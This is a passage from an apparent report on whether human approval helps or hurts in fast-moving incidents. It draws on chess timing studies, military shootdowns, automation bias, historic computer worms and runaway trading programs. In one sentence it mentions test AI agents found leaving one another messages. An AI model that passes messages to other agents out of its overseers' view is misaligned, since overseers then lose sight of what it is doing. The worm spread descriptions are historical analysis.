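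*Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions* (Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter, 2022) used a chess engine to score 80,359 moves by professionals in games that gave each player at least two hours. Each extra minute spent on a move was associated with a drop of about 2.3 percentage points in the chance of finding the engine's best move, mainly because players answer easy positions quickly and think longer about hard ones. The drop shrank to 1.6 points after the researchers adjusted for difficulty and the time left, and their measures of difficulty probably miss some of what makes a position hard. Among moves that took equally long, players with more time left chose slightly better.

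The result therefore means that a slow answer is a sign of a hard case, not that an approver should be rushed. If a manager who normally approves isolation in 20 seconds is still hesitating after three minutes, the analyst has some reason to think that the proposal is unusual and that the eventual answer is less likely than usual to be right.

### Where intuition can be trusted

Klein admired expert intuition, while Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting its errors. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they traced their disagreement to having studied different kinds of work. They agreed that an expert's intuition is trustworthy when the environment is regular enough for cues to predict outcomes and the expert has had long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Firefighting and chess meet both conditions, but long-range political forecasting does not, and forecasters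 with decades of experience can do little better than novices. They also warned that confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition is sound, because people feel equally sure whether or not it rests on real regularities.

Fires and chess positions also contain no deliberately false information. Raanan Lipshitz, in a chapter of *Decision Making in Action* (Klein, 1993), reviewed nine models of how people decide in realistic settings, including Klein's, and found that none explicitly addressed deliberately misleading information. According to the models, experts use experience to fill the gaps left by missing or ambiguous facts. This works well when the gaps are accidental, but an attacker who uses an employee's real password is counting on the defender to assume the usual innocent explanation.

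### USS Vincennes, 1988

Military crews have had to decide within minutes whether to approve lethal action, and official inquiries have examined how much their approval helped. On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when an airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, took off from Bandar Abbas and flew toward it. The crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter and shot it down about seven minutes after take-off, killing all 290 people on board.

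The US Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that the captain decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after learning of the aircraft as a possible threat. The ship's Aegis combat system had tracked it correctly. Its recordings show the aircraft climbing steadily at an airliner's speed, but crew members told the captain it was descending and speeding up. One had also reported an identification signal associated with Iranian F-14s. The signal probably came from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. The inquiry concluded that stress and the expectation of an attack had led crew members to unconsciously distort the data to fit what they already believed.

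The captain used the approval step to wait. He had planned to fire when the aircraft was 20 nautical miles away, but held off until it was about 10 miles away while the ship repeated its radio warnings. He had also told his superior's headquarters what he intended, and it agreed on condition that he warn the aircraft first. Neither the wait nor the second opinion helped, because the captain and the headquarters relied on the same mistaken reports. In the drift-diffusion model, the extra time added more evidence for the wrong choice. An independent check of the altitude on the display would have helped more than a second person's approval.

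The crew misidentified what it was facing, but its way of deciding was probably typical. Klein reports that in other air-defence incidents, officers on Aegis cruisers mostly relied on recognition and compared options less than 5 per cent of the time.

### The Patriot shootings, 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. The first was a British Tornado returning to Kuwait on 23 March, and both of its crew died. According to the board of inquiry findings that Britain's Ministry of Defence published in 2004, the Patriot's software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile (a weapon that homes in on radar) heading straight for the battery. The battery's crew sent an electronic challenge that a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, but received no reply, probably because of a fault on the Tornado.

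The crew had about one minute to decide, and they approved the launch. They had practised recognizing generic threats but had little training in spotting false alarms, and they had learned to react quickly and trust the system. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

In this case, the person in the loop added a short delay but did not correct the classification error. A longer delay would probably have saved two lives. But the crew were defending themselves, and if the classification had been right, waiting longer could have killed them.

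On 2 April another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that its software had misidentified as a ballistic missile, killing the pilot. Paul Scharre recounts in *Army of None* (2018) that a commander ordered the launchers made ready, expecting to decide later whether to fire. But the system was in automatic mode, so the order removed the last thing preventing a launch, and the commander had in effect approved the shot without knowing it.

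The US Defense Science Board, an advisory panel, examined the Patriot's record in 2005. It noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, which gave the batteries so many chances to mistake a friend for an enemy that even a very rare error was likely to happen eventually. The board recommended giving operators more control. The same problem arises when security software checks millions of logins, nearly all of them harmless, for a few hostile ones.

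### Agreeing with the machine

The Patriot crews showed signs of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when other evidence suggests it is wrong. This bias also occurs outside combat. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists breast scans with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system, and deliberately made some of the ratings wrong.

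| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 45% |

Experience hardly affected accuracy when the suggestion was right. When the suggestion was wrong, experience more than doubled accuracy, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the scans right.

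A newer trial found that training in AI does not remove the effect. Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave six written cases, with advice from a language model, to 44 physicians who had all taken a course on using AI. The group that received sound advice throughout scored 84.9 per cent for diagnosis. The other group scored 73.3 per cent after the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the six cases. If the whole loss came from those three cases, scores on them fell by about 23 points. The trial was small, and the physicians might have been more suspicious than they would be at work, because a useful tool would make errors in far fewer than half the cases.

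Deferring to a security tool can be reasonable, which is part of why it is hard to prevent. Suppose the tool's proposals to isolate machines are right 90 per cent of the time, and a hurried approver who ignores the tool's opinion is right 88 per cent of the time. Over 100 proposals, that approver makes 12 mistakes, while one who agrees to everything makes 10. However, the independent approver stops about nine of the ten wrongful isolations, but also refuses about 11 justified ones. If both kinds of mistake do equal harm, the approval step makes decisions slightly worse and also takes time. It is useful when isolating the wrong machine does much more damage than missing an attack, or when the approver knows something the tool doesn't.

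The approver's extra knowledge may be ordinary. For example, a manager who knows that the company is moving its payroll system tonight can recognize in seconds that a burst of strange logins is harmless, however convincing the tool's evidence of an attack looks. But managers who see only the tool's own summary are, like the captain of the Vincennes, approving a report that nobody has checked.

### Which security decisions are like fires

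Some security decisions come close to meeting Kahneman and Klein's conditions. Analysts in a busy operations centre see the same phishing emails, common malware and stolen passwords many times a week. Isolating a laptop or disabling one account is a standard response, and if it was a mistake, the employee usually complains within minutes. An experienced analyst's quick decision to contain such an attack probably deserves a good deal of trust, at least if the analyst has more than a few seconds to make it.

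The feedback is much worse when the analyst decides to do nothing. If the alert was real, the analyst may not find out for weeks, since the median intrusion in Mandiant's data went undetected for 14 days. Even then, the analyst may never learn which alert was the one they missed. Analysts therefore learn faster from isolating too many machines than from isolating too few. Over time this could make them too reluctant to act, and no one could tell from how confident they were.

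Approvers usually have less practice than the people asking for approval. A duty manager who handles two requests a month has little chance to learn what a bad one looks like. On a routine alert, the analyst's experience is closer to the fire officer's, and the manager mainly contributes knowledge of the business.

Rare, large decisions are more like the fire at the pumping station. Ireland's health service had no earlier cases to draw on when it had to consider disconnecting its whole network, and neither did OpenAI's staff when they found test agents leaving one another messages. In such cases an expert's first idea is closer to a guess, and the slow, deliberate comparison that recognition normally replaces is worth doing if the attack leaves time for it. The same is true of intrusions designed to look like normal work, however often an analyst has seen the normal work, because the attacker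 is imitating the familiar pattern.

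## What happened when computer worms outran the people responding?

A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another over a network, without anyone having to click a link or open a file. Each infected machine searches for others to infect, so the attack grows while defenders decide what to do. In the example of the clerk's laptop, the five-minute wait for approval only gave one attacker more time, but the same wait can let a worm multiply the number of attacking machines, by a factor that a simple formula can estimate.

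### How a worm grows

The simplest worms pick Internet addresses at random. Let N be the number of vulnerable machines and r the number of probes each infected machine sends per second. The older kind of Internet address allows 2³² combinations, about 4.3 billion, so a probe reaches a vulnerable machine with probability N/2³². Each infected machine therefore finds β = rN/2³² vulnerable machines a second. If a share i of them already has the worm, only the remaining 1 − i are new victims, which gives

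di/dt = βi(1 − i).

The solution is the logistic curve, where h is the moment when the worm has infected half of the vulnerable machines:

i(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(t − h))).

Early on, the number of infected machines doubles every 0.69/β seconds. Growth slows once most probes land on machines that already have the worm, so the curve is a stretched S.

### Slammer, January 2003

The Slammer worm began to spread shortly before 05:30 UTC on Saturday 25 January 2003, around half past midnight in New York. It exploited a flaw in Microsoft's SQL Server database software. In *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (2003), Moore, Paxson and colleagues found that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds in the first minute, and that the worm reached more than 90 per cent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. They counted a minimum of about 75,000 infected machines.

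Infections by an earlier worm, Code Red, doubled every 37 minutes in July 2001. A five-minute wait for permission to block it would have allowed about 10 per cent more infections, and an hour's wait would have tripled them. Slammer spread much faster because it fitted into a single small packet that needed no reply, whereas Code Red had to open a connection to each address and wait for an answer. Early in the outbreak, each machine infected with Slammer sent about 4,000 probes a second on average. The formula gives a doubling time of 9.9 seconds with 75,000 vulnerable machines and the measured 8.5 seconds with 88,000, so the simple model fits well.

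At that speed, infections double seven times during a one-minute wait, to about 130 times as many. The measured doubling time has a margin of error of one second either way, so the multiple could be anywhere from about 80 to 256. Infections multiply this fast only at the start of the outbreak. The table below uses the logistic formula, with one infected machine at time zero and 75,000 vulnerable ones.

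| Block takes effect after | Infected by then | Infected if the block comes a minute later | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 min | 1 | 133 | 133 |
| 1 min | 133 | 14,400 | 108 |
| 2 min | 14,400 | 72,700 | 5 |
| 3 min | 72,700 | 75,000 | 1.03 |

The third minute of delay adds the most infections, about 58,000 machines. After that, waiting longer adds almost none because almost all the vulnerable machines are already infected. The real outbreak was slower than these figures indicate from about the third minute, when the worm's own traffic began to clog the networks it was using.

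Network operators responded quickly by ordinary standards. Within an hour, many had blocked the port (the numbered channel) that Slammer used. According to Moore and colleagues, even the earliest blocks came long after the worm had infected almost every susceptible machine, so they reduced traffic but did not limit the spread. Waiting for permission could have changed the outcome only for an operator who had noticed the worm, understood it and was ready to block it within about three minutes.

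The researchers concluded that defences against such worms have to be automatic. Slammer supports that conclusion, but it is not evidence against human approval in particular, because human detection, triage and approval were each too slow on their own, and an automatic defence removes all three.

Approving a block on that port would at least have been easy, because few important services used it. The researchers point out that if Slammer had attacked through the port for ordinary web traffic, blocking it could have done more harm than the worm. An approver's judgement would then have mattered much more, but the approver would have had no extra time to decide.

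Slammer carried no code meant to do damage, but its traffic alone caused disruption. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) lists failures in Bank of America's cash machines and in the data-entry terminals of an emergency call centre near Seattle. It also describes a worse possibility, in which a worm stops probing after ten minutes and lies dormant on 75,000 machines. Defenders might then need hours or days just to identify the attack.

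### How fast would a defence have to be?

In *Internet Quarantine*, Moore, Shannon and colleagues asked how quickly any defence would need to react to contain a worm. They simulated address blacklisting, which blocks all traffic from machines known to be infected, and content filtering, which blocks packets from any machine if they contain the worm's recognizable code. Reaction time runs from the first sign of infection until the block takes effect, so it corresponds to D + U + A + E.

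Their slow worm resembled Code Red, with 360,000 vulnerable machines and ten probes a second from each infected one. They then made it faster.

| Probes per second | Limit on infections after 24 h | Blacklisting must react within | Filtering must react within |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 20 min | 2 h |
| 100 | 10% | 3 min | 18 min |
| 1,000 | 10% | Not stated | 2 min |

The paper gives the 18 minutes for a 10 per cent limit in one place and for a 1 per cent limit in another. The 10 per cent limit fits the other results better, because a worm ten times as fast should leave a tenth of the time, and on that scaling a 1 per cent limit would require about 12 minutes rather than 18.

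The 20-minute limit for blacklisting comes from the formula. With ten probes a second, an infected machine takes an average of 1/β, or 19.9 minutes, to find its first victim. If the defence blocks each infected machine sooner than that, the machine infects fewer than one other on average, and the outbreak dies out. Slammer's measured doubling time implies that its 1/β was about 12 seconds.

Blacklisting also demands more of an approver than filtering does, because it needs a new decision for each infected machine. A person approving these individually would have had about 12 seconds for each of Slammer's victims, with thousands of decisions arriving at once. A filter needs one decision, which covers every later copy of the worm, so if a person has to approve something during an outbreak, it should be a rule rather than each individual block.

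Even one decision would have had to come quickly, because filtering would have had to start within roughly two minutes to hold Slammer to 10 per cent. That limit follows from the model, in which 75,000 machines sending 4,000 probes a second spread a worm as fast as 360,000 machines sending about 830. An approver already watching might have answered in time if software had done everything else in seconds. One who had to be paged would have needed at least six minutes, by the estimate in the earlier section on alarms.

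These reaction times depend on generous assumptions about the defence. Every uninfected machine is assumed to take part and to be alerted to the worm at the same moment. The filter is assumed to recognize every copy and never block anything harmless, although a worm that rewrites its own code could evade it. The simulated worm also picks addresses purely at random, while some real worms spread faster by trying nearby machines first. However, the researchers allowed for chance by requiring the defence to succeed in 95 per cent of simulated outbreaks instead of only in the average one.

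Speed mattered less once the analysis no longer assumed that everyone takes part. If the 100 best-connected Internet providers filter the worm, they cover 99.7 per cent of the routes between networks. A worm sending 100 probes a second still infects at least 18 per cent of vulnerable machines within a day, even if the filters start instantly, because it keeps using the few routes left open. If half of all customer networks filter instead, even the slow worm infects more than 10 per cent of vulnerable machines. Removing the approval step at companies that already take part would not close those gaps. Other companies would also have to agree to filter, preferably before an outbreak.

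Some possible worms would spread too fast for people to respond. In a simulation from a 2004 paper, quoted by Granneman in *The math behind Flash Worms*, a version of Slammer that carried a complete list of targets reached 95 per cent of a million vulnerable machines in 510 milliseconds.

### Five outbreaks

Later worms varied a great deal in how much time they left and in who had to agree to the response.

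| Worm | Fix available before outbreak | First noticed | First effective action | Who authorized it | Damage by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slammer, 2003 | About 6 months | Within an hour | Port blocking within an hour, too late to limit spread | Each network's operators | Nearly all of at least 75,000 machines |
| Witty, 2004 | 1 day | Within seconds, by a research sensor | Filtering and clean-up over the following hours | Each network's operators | Most of about 12,000 machines |
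| Conficker, 2008 | 29 days | Within a day | Coordinated blocking of control addresses after about 11 weeks | Domain registries and ICANN | More than a million machines |
| WannaCry, 2017 | 59 days | The same day | Kill switch after about 7 hours | Nobody's permission needed | More than 200,000 machines |
| NotPetya at Maersk, 2017 | 105 days, partial protection | The same day | Network disconnection, which took over 2 hours | Maersk's own staff | About 45,000 PCs and 4,000 servers |

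Witty was the worm most like Slammer. It attacked firewall products made by Internet Security Systems, so every victim had made some effort at security. Shannon and Moore (2004), in *The Spread of the Witty Worm*, observed 110 infected machines in the first ten seconds, far too many to have been found by random guessing, which suggests that the attacker had prepared a target list or already controlled some machines. Witty infected most of its victims within 45 minutes and overwrote random parts of their disks. Half were inactive after 12 hours, but Shannon and Moore attribute this mainly to the worm wrecking the machines it was spreading from, rather than to the defenders' response.

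### Conficker and the daily list

Conficker is the only one of the five outbreaks in which getting permission was a large part of the defenders' work. It appeared in November 2008 and built a botnet, a network of infected computers under one controller. Each day the infected machines computed a list of 250 web addresses and tried to contact them for instructions. The controller needed to register only one of these addresses. Defenders who worked out the method could compute the same list and register every address first.

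Registering addresses costs money, and many registries (the organizations that run endings such as .com) have contracts with ICANN, the body that coordinates Internet names. According to Piscitello's *Conficker Summary and Review* (2010), the first request for ICANN's help came on 28 January 2009, from a researcher whose company had been paying for registrations itself. On 3 February, registry operators volunteered to block the addresses, and ICANN agreed to consider waiving its rules. By 12 February, the group that formed around this effort had registered every address on the list for the next ten days, according to The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011).

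Getting permission and organizing the response together took about two weeks at most. The worm had been spreading for almost ten weeks when the request reached ICANN, and by one estimate it was on 1 to 1.5 million machines by late December. A standing agreement could have saved perhaps two of the twelve weeks, less than an earlier request would have saved.

The controller then made permission to block addresses much harder to get. A new version, found in late February, would generate 50,000 addresses a day from 1 April, across more than 100 domain endings, most of them national. The defenders had under three weeks to persuade registries around the world, and some refused to block anything without a court order. Piscitello notes that when the list changes daily, even one day processing an order can hamper the response. Any registry that had to seek permission again each day would always have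 been late.

Most national registries cooperated, and the failures that The Rendon Group describes came from the defenders' mistakes. They missed one address on 10 March and another on 17 March, and more infected machines upgraded to the new version. That version could also pass updates directly between infected machines, so blocking every address would still not have cut the controller off.

Members of the group told The Rendon Group that their biggest success was keeping the controller from using the botnet. This is hard to verify, partly because nobody knows what the controller intended. They said their biggest failure was not cleaning infected computers, and at least five million machines still had the worm a year after the outbreak.

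ICANN afterwards created an expedited procedure for such emergencies. A registry can ask ICANN to waive a contract rule for an action it plans to take or has already taken. The registry can therefore respond without waiting for approval, though it takes the risk that ICANN will refuse.

### WannaCry's kill switch

WannaCry, a ransomware worm, struck on 12 May 2017. According to TechCentral, it used an attack method that the US National Security Agency had developed and a group called the Shadow Brokers had leaked in April. Marcus Hutchins, a British researcher who writes as MalwareTech, was on holiday that week. He came home from lunch at about 2:30 to many reports of infected NHS systems, according to the account quoted in Pixel Envy's *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Ransomware Attack*.

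Hutchins obtained a copy of WannaCry, saw that it contacted a web address nobody owned, and registered the address for £8.50, expecting to use it to count infections. The worm was built to stop if it got an answer from that address, so the registration halted most of its spread. The usual reconstruction puts the first infections at 07:44 UTC and the registration at 15:03, a little over seven hours later. A five-minute call for approval would have added about 1 per cent to that delay.

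Hutchins did not need to call anyone before registering the address. Healthcare Innovation's *How One Cybersecurity Expert Worked Out a "Kill Switch"* quotes him as calling the step fairly standard practice, and he had registered thousands of similar addresses before. Anyone may buy an unowned address, and doing so seldom harms anybody. In Ghanem's terms, the registration was already inside an envelope.

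Hutchins knew little about what registering the address would do, so its success was partly luck. In *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks*, MalwareTech (2017) recalls a few panicked minutes after a colleague reported, wrongly, that the registration had triggered the encryption of everyone's files. A careful approver would have asked beforehand what the registration would do, and nobody could have answered.

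Someone else would probably have registered the address if Hutchins hadn't. Virus Bulletin's *The WannaCry kill switch wasn't inserted to make someone a hero* (2017) argues that this was bound to happen, because researchers routinely register such addresses. Three days after Hutchins did so, Check Point Research's *WannaCry* (2017) reported registering the address in a new variant, which infected machines were contacting once a second. By then researchers knew what registering it would do.

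### NotPetya at Maersk

NotPetya, which struck on 27 June 2017, had no kill switch of that kind. It arrived through an update to Ukrainian accounting software and then spread inside company networks, using both the leaked method and passwords it found on infected machines. In 2018 the journalist Andy Greenberg reported in *Wired* that employees at the shipping company Maersk ran through the corridors telling colleagues to unplug their computers, and that the technical staff took more than two hours to disconnect the company's global network. At one large Ukrainian bank, the worm brought down the network in 45 seconds.

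At Maersk, the delay was in carrying out decisions. Greenberg describes people unplugging machines in the middle of meetings, which suggests they weren't waiting for approval. Maersk later said that it had reinstalled 45,000 PCs and 4,000 servers, and it put its losses at up to $300 million. According to Greenberg, the company had also approved and funded a redesign of its network security before the attack, but had not carried it out.

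### Did anyone need approval to install the fix?

Defenders could also have acted before each of the five outbreaks by installing a patch. Companies often require someone to test and approve a patch first, because a faulty one can break the software they depend on. The time-based rule applies here too, and the time available runs from the patch's release to the worm's arrival.

A company that takes 30 days to test and approve each patch, and up to a day to install it, would have been ready for Slammer and WannaCry with weeks or months to spare. Conficker arrived 29 days after its patch, so the company would have been two days late, but without the approval step it would have been patched in time. Witty arrived the evening after its fix appeared, which would have caught even a company with no approval step if it was slow to hear the news. NotPetya left plenty of time to patch, but it also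 used stolen passwords, so one unpatched machine could endanger the patched machines around it.

Most victims of Slammer and WannaCry had not installed patches that were already available. Bassill notes in *SQL Slammer* that Microsoft had published the fix for that worm in July 2002. Shannon and Moore observe that many victims of worms before Witty seemed not to know what software they were running. Such users would not have sought approval to patch it. One security firm, quoted by The Rendon Group, estimated that nearly a third of Windows computers still lacked the Conficker patch in January 2009. Some of those computers ran counterfeit copies of Windows whose owners avoided Microsoft's updates.

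Britain's National Audit Office examined how WannaCry affected the NHS in 2017. NHS Digital, which ran the health service's national computer systems, had sent alerts in March and April telling organizations to install the patch, but the Department of Health had no formal way to check whether they had done so. Some hospitals may well have been testing the patch or waiting for a manager to approve it, but the larger problem was that nobody was held accountable for failing to install it.

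In most of these outbreaks, the unpatched machines are therefore little evidence of how approval delays affected infection. Conficker and Witty are the exceptions, because a patch-approval process of ordinary length could have determined whether a company was infected. If attackers act sooner after a patch is released, approval time could determine the outcome in more cases.

### Worms in software registries

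In 2025 worms began to spread through package registries, public libraries from which programmers download ready-made code. Shai-Hulud appeared that September on npm, the main registry for JavaScript. When a programmer installed an infected package, the worm searched the machine for passwords and the tokens that allow software to publish on npm. It then used the tokens to publish infected versions of the programmer's packages, which infected other people in turn.

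The security company ReversingLabs traced the first infected package to 14 September, and researchers raised the alarm publicly on the 15th. The worm was evidently still spreading on the 16th, when it reached packages published by CrowdStrike. GitHub, which runs npm, removed more than 500 infected packages, but does not say in its account how long each one stayed available.

GitHub's response used both of the methods in *Internet Quarantine*. Removing known packages is a form of blacklisting, which works only if each package is removed before it infects the next programmer. GitHub also blocked new uploads that matched the worm's known traits, which is content filtering. GitHub had an advantage that nobody had against Slammer, because every copy of the worm had to pass through its servers and it could act without asking a hundred other companies.

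A second version in November 2025 spread to roughly 800 packages. It published stolen passwords in public GitHub repositories (project folders), and the security company Wiz reported about 1,000 new repositories every half-hour early in the outbreak. At that rate, a five-minute wait for approval would have allowed about 170 more, which is a real harm but a small fraction of the more than 25,000 repositories Wiz counted in all.

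In these outbreaks, a missing approval step helped the attacker because the stolen tokens let a program publish code without a person confirming it. After the first outbreak, GitHub announced that programmers publishing from their own machines would have to confirm each release with a second factor, such as a security key, and that tokens would expire sooner. A worm can copy a token in milliseconds, but it then has to wait for a person to touch the key, and that person may question a request they didn't expect.

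Users can also protect themselves by waiting to install new versions. In September 2025 pnpm, a popular tool for installing npm packages, added a setting that ignores any version younger than a chosen age. A company that set the age to three days would never install an infected version that GitHub removed within two days. But it would also receive urgent fixes three days late unless someone made an exception. That delay would be too long against a worm like Witty, which came one day after the fix.

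## What do runaway trades in automated markets show?

Stock and futures exchanges record the time of almost every order, so when a trading program goes wrong, investigators can often see how long people took to notice the fault, understand it and stop it. The harm grows quickly, because a faulty program can trade billions of dollars' worth of shares while its owners are still working out what it is doing.

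Exchanges and trading firms have had to decide which protective actions a program may take without human approval. They rely mainly on these safeguards, which affect different parts of the time-based rule.

| Safeguard | What it does | Effect on timing |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trade limit | Refuses an order that is too large before it reaches the exchange | Strengthens the barrier (P) |
| Circuit breaker | Pauses trading for everyone after a sharp price move | Adds to the time available (T) |
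| Kill switch | Cancels all of one firm's open orders and blocks new ones | Shortens execution (E) |

Pre-trade limits and circuit breakers work without anyone's approval. A kill switch often needs a person to press it, so the firm still has to notice the problem and agree to stop trading.

### The five-second pause

In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and recovered within about half an hour. Two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), published their final report as *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). According to the report's summary, reproduced in the blog post *Flash Crash report released* (2010), a mutual fund company used a program to sell 75,000 E-mini futures, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. The program was set to make up 9 per cent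 of recent trading, whatever the price, so it sold faster as other traders became more active.

| New York time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | The fund's program starts selling |
| 2:41–2:44 | The futures price falls about 3% |
| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | The price falls another 1.7% |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange's software pauses trading in the futures |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price steadies and then rises |
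| About 2:51 | The fund's program stops selling |
| About 3:00 | Most shares are back at normal prices |

The exchange, run by CME Group, paused trading without needing anyone to recognize a crash. The CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) explains that many traders leave stop-loss orders, which are standing instructions to sell if the price falls to a certain level. The exchange's software pauses trading when the latest price would set off a chain of these orders and push the price outside a set range. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades took place (IFM, 2011).

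Five seconds is too short for most people to understand a crash, so programs probably placed many of the new buy orders. If the pause had needed the duty manager's five-minute approval, it would have come too late, because the steepest part of the fall took about four and a half minutes.

CME Group (2010) says the pause led to the recovery by letting buyers return. It has an interest in saying so, and its executive chairman had already told the Senate that its markets "functioned properly" that day (Duffy, 2010). But the timing supports the claim. The price hit its low for the day just as the pause began, then recovered even though the fund's program still had more than half its contracts to sell and kept selling.

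But one case cannot show what would have happened without a pause. Prices can reverse quickly while trading continues, as they did on 15 October 2014, when the price of US government bonds jumped and fell back within about 12 minutes. There was no major news, and a joint report by US authorities found no single cause.

How long a pause needs to be also depends on what people have to work out. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, an advisory committee to the two regulators thought the five-second pause had worked well but might be too short after a big news event.

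### Disputes over the cause

The regulators' account gives the fund's sale a leading role. By Duffy's figures, traders exchanged about 1.6 million of these contracts in the hour around the crash, so the fund's 75,000 made up less than 5 per cent. That share may understate the sale's importance, because much of the volume was high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell very quickly, passing the same contracts back and forth. In one 14-second stretch they traded more than 27,000 contracts and ended up with only about 200 more than they started with.

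Between 2:32 and 2:45, investors who wanted to build up or reduce a holding sold about 30,000 more contracts than they bought. The fund sold about 35,000 in that time, enough to account for the whole gap.

The data company Nanex attributed the crash to delays in price information from the New York Stock Exchange, combined with bad news from Greece and the futures sale, according to *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (2012). The regulators did not consider the delays the main cause. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) concludes that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it by trading ahead of slower participants. A later version of the paper reports that these traders' pattern of trading did not change as prices fell. US prosecutors charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with contributing to the crash by placing large orders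 he meant to cancel, and he pleaded guilty in 2016.

### Shares without buyers

Prices of many individual shares collapsed after the futures had begun to recover. Trading firms had set their own programs to stop when prices moved too far, so that people could assess the situation. Those people had to decide whether the prices were real or a data error, and whether a disaster had happened that they hadn't heard about.

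*Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* (Berman, 2010), by an SEC official, describes market participants' answers. Many firms weren't confident about what they were seeing, so they traded less or not at all. As buyers disappeared, some shares sold for a penny. Procter & Gamble was down 23 per cent in one minute and 36 per cent in the next, then rose more than 25 per cent in five minutes. Berman finds it telling that nobody put up about $25 million to buy the shares at the 23 per cent discount.

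Each firm's caution was reasonable, but the market needed some of them to keep buying. Stopping did harm here, and the stop lasted until people decided to restart. The damage was concentrated in a small part of the market. Over the worst 20 minutes, more than 98 per cent of shares traded were within 10 per cent of their 2:40 price.

The firms had also stopped at different times. Berman argues that a pause works much better if everyone pauses together, which was easier for futures because they traded on a single exchange. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in some shares while other exchanges carried on. The regulators' preliminary report records a disagreement about whether this gave buyers time to arrive or merely sent sellers elsewhere. The SEC told Congress that the Dow Jones index's 9.16 per cent fall was too small to trigger the market-wide circuit breaker.

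### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, which accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares, lost more than $460 million because a technician had copied new software to only seven of its eight order-routing servers. The eighth still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (SEC, 2013) describes the failure. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

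Knight's system began emailing staff about an error in the old code at 8:01 a.m. and sent 97 of these emails before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Staff had 89 minutes to respond before the market opened, about four times as long as the clerk's company needs after its alarm sounds.

When the market opened, the eighth server began processing customers' orders. The old code no longer counted how many shares it had already traded, so it kept sending new orders. Knight made 4 million trades in response to 212 customer orders in about 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 trades a second.

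Senior staff saw large positions building up when the market opened and quickly recognized that something unusual was happening. Finding the source took much longer because the positions appeared in an account that also held trades from elsewhere, and the monitoring display fell behind under the load.

Technical staff looked for the fault while the system kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working. Those servers then ran the old code too, and the problem got worse. Reverting to the previous version is a common fix for a bad update, so a manager asked to approve it might well have agreed.

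The SEC found that Knight had no procedures to guide staff in such an incident, and that they needed clear guidance on when to disconnect the system. Most of the 45 minutes seems to have gone on diagnosis, and the SEC does not describe anyone proposing to disconnect and waiting for permission. The loss averaged about $10 million for each minute of faulty trading, so a five-minute wait for permission could have cost around $50 million. Disconnecting first would have let staff diagnose the fault without losing more money.

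A program could have disconnected the system much sooner. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the positions appeared, but had not connected it to anything that could block orders. The firm ended up with about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions, so at the average rate it would have passed the limit within a second. A limit that low might sometimes have stopped harmless trading, since the account had other uses. But Knight also lacked the automatic firm-wide limit that an SEC rule required.

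### Citigroup's 711 warnings

Nobody at Knight had approved the runaway orders. At Citigroup in London, a trader approved them twice.

On 2 May 2022 the trader meant to sell shares worth $58 million, but typed 58 million into the box for the number of units instead of the one for their value. This created an order for $444 billion, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority. Because a price feed was missing, the box the trader used to check the order showed minus 58 million, which looked right.

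At 08:56 the software displayed 711 warnings in a single window, with only the first 18 visible. Some came from hard limits, which a trader can't override. The trader overrode the rest, which came from soft limits, without scrolling through the list. A second window showed that about $196 billion of orders remained, and the trader clicked "OK". The sale began at 08:56:40, so the trader spent at most 40 seconds on both windows. Reading every warning in that time would have required a speed of about 18 a second.

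| What stopped the orders | Value |
|---|---|
| Hard limits refused 58 orders | $248 billion |
| The trading system did not accept 7 more | $7 billion |
| The trading system suspended 242 during the sale | $163 billion |
| The trader cancelled what was left | Most of $24.6 billion |

Software therefore stopped about 94 per cent of the order's value. The trading program also happened to give the trader time, because it was spreading the sale over the rest of the day. It had sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order.

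The trader noticed the problem at 09:07, when a separate risk screen showed a large and growing negative position in European shares. The cancellation went through at 09:10:30, after several attempts. The trader took about three-quarters of the 13 minutes and 50 seconds to notice the problem, and the rest to find the error and cancel. The trader did not need anyone's permission to cancel. European share prices had fallen sharply by the time the cancellation went through, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

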